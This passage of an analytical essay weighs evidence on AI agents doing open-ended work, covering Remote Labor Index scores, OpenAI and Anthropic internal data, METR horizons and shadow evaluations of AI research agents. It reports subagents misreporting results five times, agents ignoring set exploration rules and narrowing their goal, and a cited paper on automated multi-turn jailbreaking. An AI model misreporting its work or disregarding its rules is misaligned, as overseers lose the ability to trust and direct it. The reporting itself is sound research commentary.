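Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about six points either way, so it doesn't explain the lead over the other models or the rise from 2.5%. An agent that passes on roughly 100 projects must also be completing more than logos and short texts. But the score combines all the fields, so the rate in architecture or product design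 could be much lower.

### What the 41.3% counts

Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. Because it includes ties, and would include a case where both versions were merely adequate, it is not the rate at which Fable 5.2 beats professionals.

The agent's work on each project is compared only with that of the freelancer who did the job. How often a second freelancer would match the first is unknown. The rate might be well below 100%, just as maintainers in METR's study rejected many human patches that their projects had already adopted. The agent's 41.3% might therefore be closer to ordinary professional performance than it looks, but it could also be far behind.

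The index counts every project equally, whatever its length. If the agent passes mainly on short projects, it could match the professionals on 41.3% of projects even though those projects account for much less than 41.3% of the paid hours.

For a client, the 58.7% of projects that fail matter as much as the successes. Suppose an attempt by an agent costs $20 and a freelancer charges the median $200. A client who tries the agent first and hires the freelancer after a failure pays on average

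$20 + 0.587 × $200 ≈ $137

This saves $63, so it is worthwhile if checking the agent's work and waiting longer cost the client less than that. A client who can see at a glance that a logo is wrong would save money, but one who needs an engineer to check the drawings for a container home probably wouldn't. A client who accepts bad drawings without checking them could lose far more than $63.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

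AI companies delegate work to agents every day, and unlike Upwork's clients, their staff can step in halfway. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that works on clearly specified research tasks "under human direction" and can manage some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

"Under human direction" is an important part of the definition. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' requests as successes or failures, and found that success rates for tasks of several lengths generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. These may well have been the more open-ended ones, since it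 is easier to tell whether a bug is gone than whether an analysis is good.

A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed with no intervention at all. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimated human time | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
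|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If an agent completes about a third of one-day tasks without help, a manager could not leave it alone with a job that takes several days. This doesn't contradict the September announcement, but it shows how much the announcement depends on the human direction.

Interventions are also hard to interpret. A researcher might step in because an agent had misunderstood the experiment, or just to ask for a logarithmic scale on a plot. A human intern would need some of the same help, and there is no figure for how often interns complete such tasks without asking anything.

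Success varied even more by type of work than by length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Someone who asks an agent to monitor a training run has usually already decided what counts as trouble, such as a sudden jump in the error. Inference code has to fit into a large existing system, run fast and stay correct on many machines.

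The 25% success rate on delegated inference code is low for work whose speed and correctness can be measured, but it is compatible with AlphaEvolve's improvements to this sort of code at Google, where the task was better prepared. Google's engineers had already isolated the block to be improved and written an evaluator, and AlphaEvolve could discard any number of failed attempts. A researcher who delegates a whole change to an agent usually hasn't isolated the code or written an evaluator, and wants the first result to work.

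The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop" (careless machine-made work). They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that OpenAI had sampled, but that its coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

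OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. OpenAI's staff don't pay these prices themselves, and running more agents doesn't necessarily mean getting more done. But the survey answer is hard to explain if agents wasted as much time as they saved.

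The two findings are consistent if checking is usually quick. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless" and prefers to measure horizons at 80%. This is right for a chain of tasks that nobody checks. At 50% each, three tasks in a row all succeed only 12.5% of the time, compared with 51% at 80% each. But a researcher who can see within ten minutes that a task has failed may be glad to delegate at a 46% success rate.

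### When people choose different tasks

The rise from 23% to 46% may overstate how much the agents improved, because researchers could also have learned to give them more suitable work. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period.

The effect could be large. If agents consistently succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, and researchers delegated only these two kinds, the overall success rate would be 30% when one task in ten was monitoring. Raising that share to four in ten would increase the overall rate to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

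Selection can also lower an agent's success rate, because people who come to trust it may give it harder jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual Codex users who had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's own researchers also delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Comparing tasks of the same estimated length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task in October could still be messier than one in March.

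Most of the rise is probably real, since models improved a lot on fixed benchmarks over the same months, but the figures can't show how much. OpenAI could find out by saving a few hundred of March's requests, with the code as it was then, and giving them to October's agents.

Very little of what the agents wrote in August was high-level planning, although their use had grown in every category of research work. According to OpenAI, people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Most of the delegated tasks were therefore briefs or specifications that a researcher had already derived from a broader aim.

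### How Anthropic counts a task that Claude led

OpenAI's percentages are shares of delegated tasks, so they don't measure how much work the agents do overall. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy it.

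Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so one ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. This keeps many trivial tasks from inflating the 26% figure. The figure is not a success rate, because Claude could have attempted 30% of the work and led nearly all of it, or attempted 60% and failed at more than half.

One weakness is that the ratings come partly from Claude itself. Agents overestimated their own scores in the engineering tasks of Cole and colleagues, and Claude might also be generous when rating its own company's use of it. A steady bias couldn't produce the rise from under 1% to 26%, though a change in the rating model might distort the trend. People who didn't know Claude's answers could rate a sample of the same tasks to show how far to trust the percentages.

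The work Anthropic counts is closer to an abstract goal than a benchmark task is, because the prompt is broad and Claude has to work out the steps. But it is still more specific than a broad aim, since in the pipeline case everyone agreed that the pipeline should work again.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Kinniment and colleagues at METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, which is odd if agents complete only 35% of one-day tasks at OpenAI. Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues from internal data of this kind that benchmarks are badly misleading. Naam had already made a sceptical case about self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

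His main comparison is at 80% success. He converts models' scores on a general index of AI capability into estimated METR horizons, then compares these with the horizons inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

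The success rates in the table above allow a rough check. If each band stands for its geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, METR's curve can pass through both points and give a horizon for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than those in the table, but 16 minutes is close enough to 12 to suggest that Naam has read the internal data correctly. His claim that the internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts also fits. At 50%, however, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The gap with METR's 27 hours is also smaller at 50%, about 12-fold. Much of the strength of Naam's argument therefore comes from the choice of 80%.

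The two measures also determine task length differently. METR mostly times contractors, who took at least five times as long as maintainers who knew the code. OpenAI estimates how long a person would need for a task in its own research. If its estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task it labels as 12 minutes could take a METR contractor an hour or more. That difference alone would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to less than 7.

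Real tasks, unlike METR's, may also be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, or to read a file it has no permission to open. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. On the curve used earlier for METR's horizons, where b was 0.6, tasks have to be about five times shorter to reach 94% than to reach 80%. If 20% or more of requests were impossible, the agent couldn't reach 80% overall however short the tasks were. Naam answers the objection about impossible tasks, along with doubts about the capability index and the possibility that Anthropic, whose data he mostly lacks, is far ahead.

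Together, these corrections could account for nearly all of the 33-fold gap, but both rest on assumed numbers. Some of the gap probably comes from the reason Naam gives, that benchmark designers favour tasks a program can mark and so leave out much of what makes real work messy. The Remote Labor Index results also fit this explanation. The index's median project takes 11.5 hours. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and the same curve should succeed on about 68% of projects of that length, but the best model passed on 41.3%. The fields differ, since METR doesn't test animation or architecture, but the shortfall is what one would expect if briefs are harder than specifications of the same length.

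Naam is right that METR's 27 hours is not the length of job a company can give an agent without supervision. He is less convincing when he treats the internal horizon as the true value of what METR measures. For a fair comparison, METR's contractors would need to time a sample of OpenAI's delegated tasks, excluding requests that no one could have fulfilled.

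## Broad aims and the choice of what to build

An agent given a broad aim has to narrow it down itself, a step OpenAI's researchers usually took themselves before they delegated a task. The best direct evidence on how agents handle this step comes from research projects, because engineering tests usually specify what the agent should make.

### Judgement without a score

Suppose the grocery shop's owner asks an agent to reduce waste and leaves it to work on its own. The shop throws away 20 loaves and 3 kg of fish a day. Bread fills most of the bin but the fish costs more, so the agent has to choose which problem to work on. It chooses bread and writes a new ordering rule.

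After a week, the shop is throwing away 18 loaves a day. This could mean that the rule works, or only that the weather was good. After a month, the figure is still 18. The agent could keep adjusting the rule, or it could conclude that the real problem is the bakery van, which arrives at noon, after the morning customers have gone. In that case it should drop the rule and try to move the delivery, even though that means abandoning a month's work. If waste later falls to five loaves, the agent has to decide whether that is good enough for a shop that wants bread on the shelf at closing time.

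All of these decisions call for engineering judgement, the ability to choose well among designs when tests and scores don't identify the best one. A scored goal makes most of them easier, because the evaluator shows when an approach has stopped improving and a bad choice takes little work to discover.

### Shadow evaluations

Tests of AI on research have mostly left this judgement out or measured it badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier tests into two main groups. In the larger group, a program scores the result, so a person has already decided what counts as success. In the other, developers send AI-written papers to blind peer review, which is a noisy measure. Two committees that reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also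 submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

Their alternative, published in August 2026, is the shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central research question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task is to design a detector that can tell, without access to the right answers, when accuracy has dropped, and that raises an alarm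 then but ignores harmless changes in the data.

These aims were not completely broad, because the agents didn't choose the questions and received a paragraph of context for each. The Personas paragraph listed three things the agent should produce. The TabPFN paragraph described the internal features that set these models apart, and included a warning that a detector that ignored them would miss useful information. The approach was otherwise open.

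Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general scaffold. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for GPUs, its own computer and access to the open web. It could delegate work to subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it on a NeurIPS form. The researchers set a deadline of five days and extended it to six. They also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable final version, but gave no advice on the research.

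The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also started with good ideas. Both reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

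### From good ideas to weak papers

The agents had trouble between the first ideas and the final draft. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs to find out why.

Both agents settled on an approach much too early. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results, and never tried the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial data. It had started with its most ambitious idea, so each rejection left it with a weaker one.

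Small experiments are a poor basis for rejecting ideas. If two of six ideas work and a quick test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that both good ideas appear to fail is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. With larger tests that detect a real effect 80% of the time, it falls to 4%. The agent could have run larger tests, since it finished with 59% of its model budget unused.

The TabPFN agent ran out of ideas and changed the goal. It wrote a paper arguing that no detector based on the models' internal workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal will fail. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, so the agent may well have been right to reject them. But it was wrong to generalize from them and to stop looking.

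The paper also proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen considered the detector a copy of earlier methods.

In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended accepting the agents' papers. It raised many of the points that the human experts raised later, including that the Personas agent had chosen its traits by hand. But it listed these points among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all of the criticisms about equal weight. They answered serious objections by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, saw the hypotheses grow "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers,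 which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The agents could detect failure, or at least had a tool that could, but they rarely responded by starting again. They could have given a new subagent the question without the history of failed attempts, much as a research group might bring in a new colleague. They used subagents constantly, but hardly ever for this.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might use such AI reviewers to train better researchers, since the reviewers seemed better at judging the work than the agents were at doing it. The evidence for this is thin, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

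One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues think that models have learned from human writing how long work takes, and don't account for being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in those hours. The agents also acknowledged the rules on minimum exploration time early on but later ignored them. Both papers ran one page over the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them from the conference before review.

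The researchers found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught every case. The agents seem to have kept to the aim of honest research, and even reported that their own papers fell below the required standard, but they didn't find a way to meet it.

### How much two cases can show

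Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Africa remarked, in an aside marked as unsuitable for the formal review, that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". An outside expert might not have minded that. But the complaints about hand-picked data and unsupported conclusions don't depend on preferring the original method, and the agents' own reviewer made several of them.

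A more serious gap is that no person worked under the same conditions as the agents. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time. Good researchers also often have papers rejected, so a rejection after six days doesn't show that the agents did worse than a skilled person would have in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents had to answer only one question from each paper and left much of their budget unused, so extra time would probably have produced longer papers with the same faults. This is convincing about the agents, but it doesn't show how people would have done. A fairer comparison would give the questions to capable researchers for the same six days, then have outsiders review all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

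The scaffold might explain these failures, since its bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each one lost some of the agent's working memory. The researchers therefore repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for testing the best one properly. It improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contained no new contribution. A defect specific to OpenClaw therefore can't be the main explanation. A scaffold that managed time and restarts better might still help, and two thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought scaffold limitations might explain a failed run.

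The task may have encouraged one of the failures. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing, so a negative result was the easiest thing to submit.

The researchers also disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents committed to an early belief and reasoned badly from it. Members of the core team disclose that they doubt AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a view that could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. They also recruited collaborators with other views. The median collaborator had given the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so failure didn't seem certain beforehand.

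Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models, and it did better with more reasoning than it did in pilot runs without any. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the stronger Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. After the pilots, they did ask Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold, which is also an open-ended design task. It put too much weight on a single example and added and removed rules without addressing the underlying problems.

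### METR's judgement tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tested newer models on tasks that call for judgement, alongside the time-horizon measurements. One task was to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess. This is closer to a broad aim than the shadow evaluations were, because the model has to decide what is worth measuring. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Yet the update rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

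The two verdicts are compatible if a proposal only has to be competent to clear the bar, but has to be one METR would want to build to count as "useful". A model might propose a test in which agents run a simulated shop, with clear instructions and a sensible marking scheme. The proposal could be competent and still be of no use to METR, because an existing test covers the same skill or because next year's models would all get full marks. This is an inference, but it fits the shadow evaluations, where the agents produced complete papers that added little to what experts already knew.

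On this reading, the ratings show progress within a year, but the staff's verdict shows that METR wouldn't use the results yet. METR would presumably have no interest in many evaluations proposed by people either. Judging the models' designs blind alongside designs from human specialists would show how high the standard is.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can check whether such an argument is good, so the task directly tests the ability to recognise quality. An agent that is weak at this will have trouble judging its own ideas, however many it can generate. But philosophy is very different from engineering, and a model that judges arguments poorly could still be good at judging a bridge design.

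METR's earlier finding that agents were weaker at strategic judgement also applied to stealth and modelling an adversary. It was based partly on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The aim of mimicking sunlight leaves open what counts as success. A lamp for growing tomatoes needs the right wavelengths, while a lamp that makes a windowless office feel sunny may need nearly parallel rays and a convincing blue sky around them. Someone has to decide which properties matter, how closely to match them and what to sacrifice to reduce the cost.

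In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the same model showed weak judgement about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

The sunlight problem has apparently become a regular test. METR's (2026) summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1, published at the start of September, lists a task called Sunlight, which measures how well an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report on it. Later that month, METR (2026) described Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic had the chance to edit both summaries before METR approved them.

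### A search for relatives of CRISPR

An example from biology is harder to reconcile with the view that agents can't tell what is worth finding. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists turned it into a tool for editing genes. A bacterium stores short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences in its own DNA, and its enzymes use copies of those pieces to recognise the same virus and cut it. Biologists noticed the repeats in the 1980s, about two decades before anyone knew what they were for, so recognising that a strange pattern deserves attention can matter a great deal.

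In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the find as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. If every agent ran the whole time, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

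No evaluator can score how scientifically interesting a stretch of DNA is. If the agents picked this pattern out of an enormous database by themselves, they recognised a promising result without a score, something the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work; Mestre called it "essentially the same finding". Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. Mestre thinks the more likely explanation is that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, and he doesn't allege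 deliberate copying.

If Anthropic's account of its data is right, the overlap with Copenhagen isn't very damaging. Two groups searching similar DNA data for CRISPR-like systems may well find the same one. The overlap counts slightly in the agents' favour, because specialists had independently thought the pattern worth pursuing. But it weakens any claim that the agents saw something people had missed.

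How much guidance people gave matters more for the question of judgement. Anthropic's biologists might have asked the agents for anything new and interesting in the databases, or told them to look for repeats next to a certain family of enzymes in viruses. In the second case, people would have chosen the problem and defined success, and the agents would have carried out a very large search. It also matters who selected the final result. The 950 agents probably produced many candidates, and a biologist who picked the best one from a long list would deserve much of the credit for recognising it.

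Reading the original instructions, any later messages from staff and the agents' own ranking of candidates would settle most of this. A stronger test would be to repeat the search with a deliberately vague instruction and have biologists who don't know the first result assess the top few candidates. Until then, the discovery is good evidence that agents can search a huge space for something resembling a known kind of object, but weak evidence that they can decide what to look for.

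### Agents with more freedom to choose

In a few other projects, agents came closer to finding a worthwhile problem for themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list two research systems whose papers passed blind review in 2025, and mention an app from one of their own earlier experiments. Their small Personas finding is another example.

| Case | What the AI system did | Direction or help from people | Outside verdict |
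|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2, from Sakana AI | Generated research ideas, ran experiments, wrote papers | No code templates, but a workshop with a set theme | One of three papers passed the acceptance threshold |
| Zochi, from the company Intology | Ran a language-research project from start to finish | Help with the manuscript, internal review and replies to reviewers | Acceptance at ACL, a leading language-technology conference |
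| An iPhone app | Built and released the app with Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | An engineering task | Release to users |
| A finding in the Personas run | Tested whether a model trained on a harmful style also behaves harmfully | The research question and a request for a test of this general kind | "Significant" to the expert reviewer, in a paper the reviewer rejected |

Zochi's result looks the strongest of these because its paper was accepted to the main proceedings of a large conference, which have a higher bar than a workshop. The paper described an automated way to get language models to break their rules over several turns of conversation. But success at this task is fairly easy to measure, since a test can count how often a model breaks its rules. People also helped at the stages where authors decide how to present a contribution and answer objections, tasks that the agents in the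 shadow evaluations handled badly.

The app shows that an agent can take software all the way to release. Judging whether the app was worth making would require knowing whether people wanted to use it.

The Personas finding is more modest and in some ways more encouraging. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations. The agent found that training on the style alone didn't have this effect. Africa thought this was unexpected and knew of no public paper reporting it, so the agent had produced at least one result an expert wanted to know about. The agent had chosen the experiment itself, though the context had asked for some test of behaviour it hadn't trained directly. A more experienced researcher might have noticed the result, dropped the rest of the paper and spent the remaining budget finding out why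 training on the style didn't have the same effect.

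## Whether skill at measurable tasks carries over to open-ended ones

The agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments competently but gave up on good ideas too early. Some researchers expect this weakness to fade as models keep improving at tasks a program can check. Others expect it to last and to limit the value of all the other improvements. The optimistic argument goes roughly as follows:

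1. General-purpose models are rapidly getting better at measurable tasks.
2. People can divide most open-ended work into measurable parts, or have another model judge the whole.
3. Training on those parts and judgements improves engineering judgement in general, not only on the trained tasks.
4. So models will become good at open-ended design as well.

Developers can train models directly on open-ended work if they find a usable reward for it, so the argument doesn't require coding skill to carry over to design on its own.

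### Where progress has sped up

Few people now dispute that measurable skill is rising fast, but it is less clear how many kinds of task this applies to. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three measures (its own capability index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

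The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, which suggests that progress did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If this is right, it counts against the optimistic argument. A program scores WeirdML too, so training on some checkable coding tasks would have failed to speed up progress even on a similar one, and a client's brief is much less similar. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

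The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index gives the argument more support. Human evaluators judge the commissioned projects in the index, so fast progress isn't confined to work that a program can grade. However, the cause of the rise is unknown, and developers may have trained their models on similar projects.

### Using a marking scheme as a reward

Dividing a project into measurable parts is often much of the design work, as it was for Simon's battleship. The alternative is to have a model judge the whole result, usually with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain.

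Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this in medicine and science. A strong model wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and a judge model marked the answers. In the simplest version, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Here is how their weights might apply to two designs for the shop's bakery counter:

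| Criterion | Weight | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the radiator clear | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | No |
| Avoids blocking the fire exit | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | Yes |
| Drawing, model and pictures agree | 0.7 (important) | Yes | Yes |
| Lists materials and prices | 0.3 (optional) | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Design B is unusable but still earns two thirds of the marks, because the marks for its price list partly offset those lost for the blocked radiator. Covering either counter in chrome, which the owner dislikes but never mentioned, would not lower its score. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle, and got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

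The researchers used this method to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking schemes written by doctors, the model scored up to 31% higher than the same model trained on a judge's plain score out of ten. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. Both figures are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score from 20 to about 26.

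The gain on GPQA-Diamond shows transfer, since the model trained on written answers and improved at multiple-choice ones. But the transfer was from tasks graded by judgment to tasks with checkable answers, and the optimistic argument depends mostly on transfer in the opposite direction.

A smaller experiment compared sources of the reward, using 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing:

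| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's plain score | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubrics came from people or from a good existing answer, which nobody has for broad aims. Rubrics that a model wrote without such an answer kept about two thirds of the improvement over the plain score (8.1 of 12 points), so the method still helps without an expert answer, but less. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than a rubric written for the question.

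GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and the main tests, so Qwen may partly have learned to produce answers that this model rates highly. A medical answer of a few paragraphs is also very different from the design of a counter or a processor, where one choice affects dozens of others.

### Whether models can learn taste

The step from better answers to better judgement is the hardest to support. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one encouraging experiment that used both checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either type of reward alone, which suggests that the two kinds of training support each other.

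Some researchers have tried to train taste directly. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), one model learned to judge which of two papers was better, using citations as the measure of quality. A second model then learned to propose ideas guided by the first model's judgements. The paper concludes that models can learn scientific taste from the research community's feedback. Citations partly reflect quality, but they also reward fashionable topics, so a model that optimises for them may learn to propose popular ideas instead of good ones. Most engineering designs also have no equivalent of a citation count.

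Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can judge an idea before anyone has tested it, but someone had already reduced the problem to two ideas and a benchmark. By contrast, the TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluations had to decide whether six quick tests had failed because its ideas were bad or because the tests were too small.

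Rubrics could reward that kind of decision too, if they covered a whole project. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses them for research plans, which must explain how to carry out each step and why it is necessary. The reward depends only on the plan, since the model isn't expected to run any experiments. Such training may well teach a model to plan, but it can't teach the model to notice during a project that the plan is failing. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies expert rubrics to agents as dense rewards, meaning frequent feedback instead of a single mark at the end, which is closer to what a long design project would need.

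However, better judges won't be enough unless training also teaches agents to act on serious criticism, which the agents in the shadow evaluations rarely did.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies offer a test of whether skill at measurable tasks carries over to open-ended ones, because a new AI model is an engineered product with many possible designs. If AI helps a company produce better models faster, it must be contributing something to an open-ended project.

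In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much this was happening at Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

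| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Brinsa also reports that the METR team was not unanimous, and that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

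METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and thought that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, so its judgement deserves considerable weight. But it noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The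 80% figure is especially hard to check because the reasons for it were redacted.

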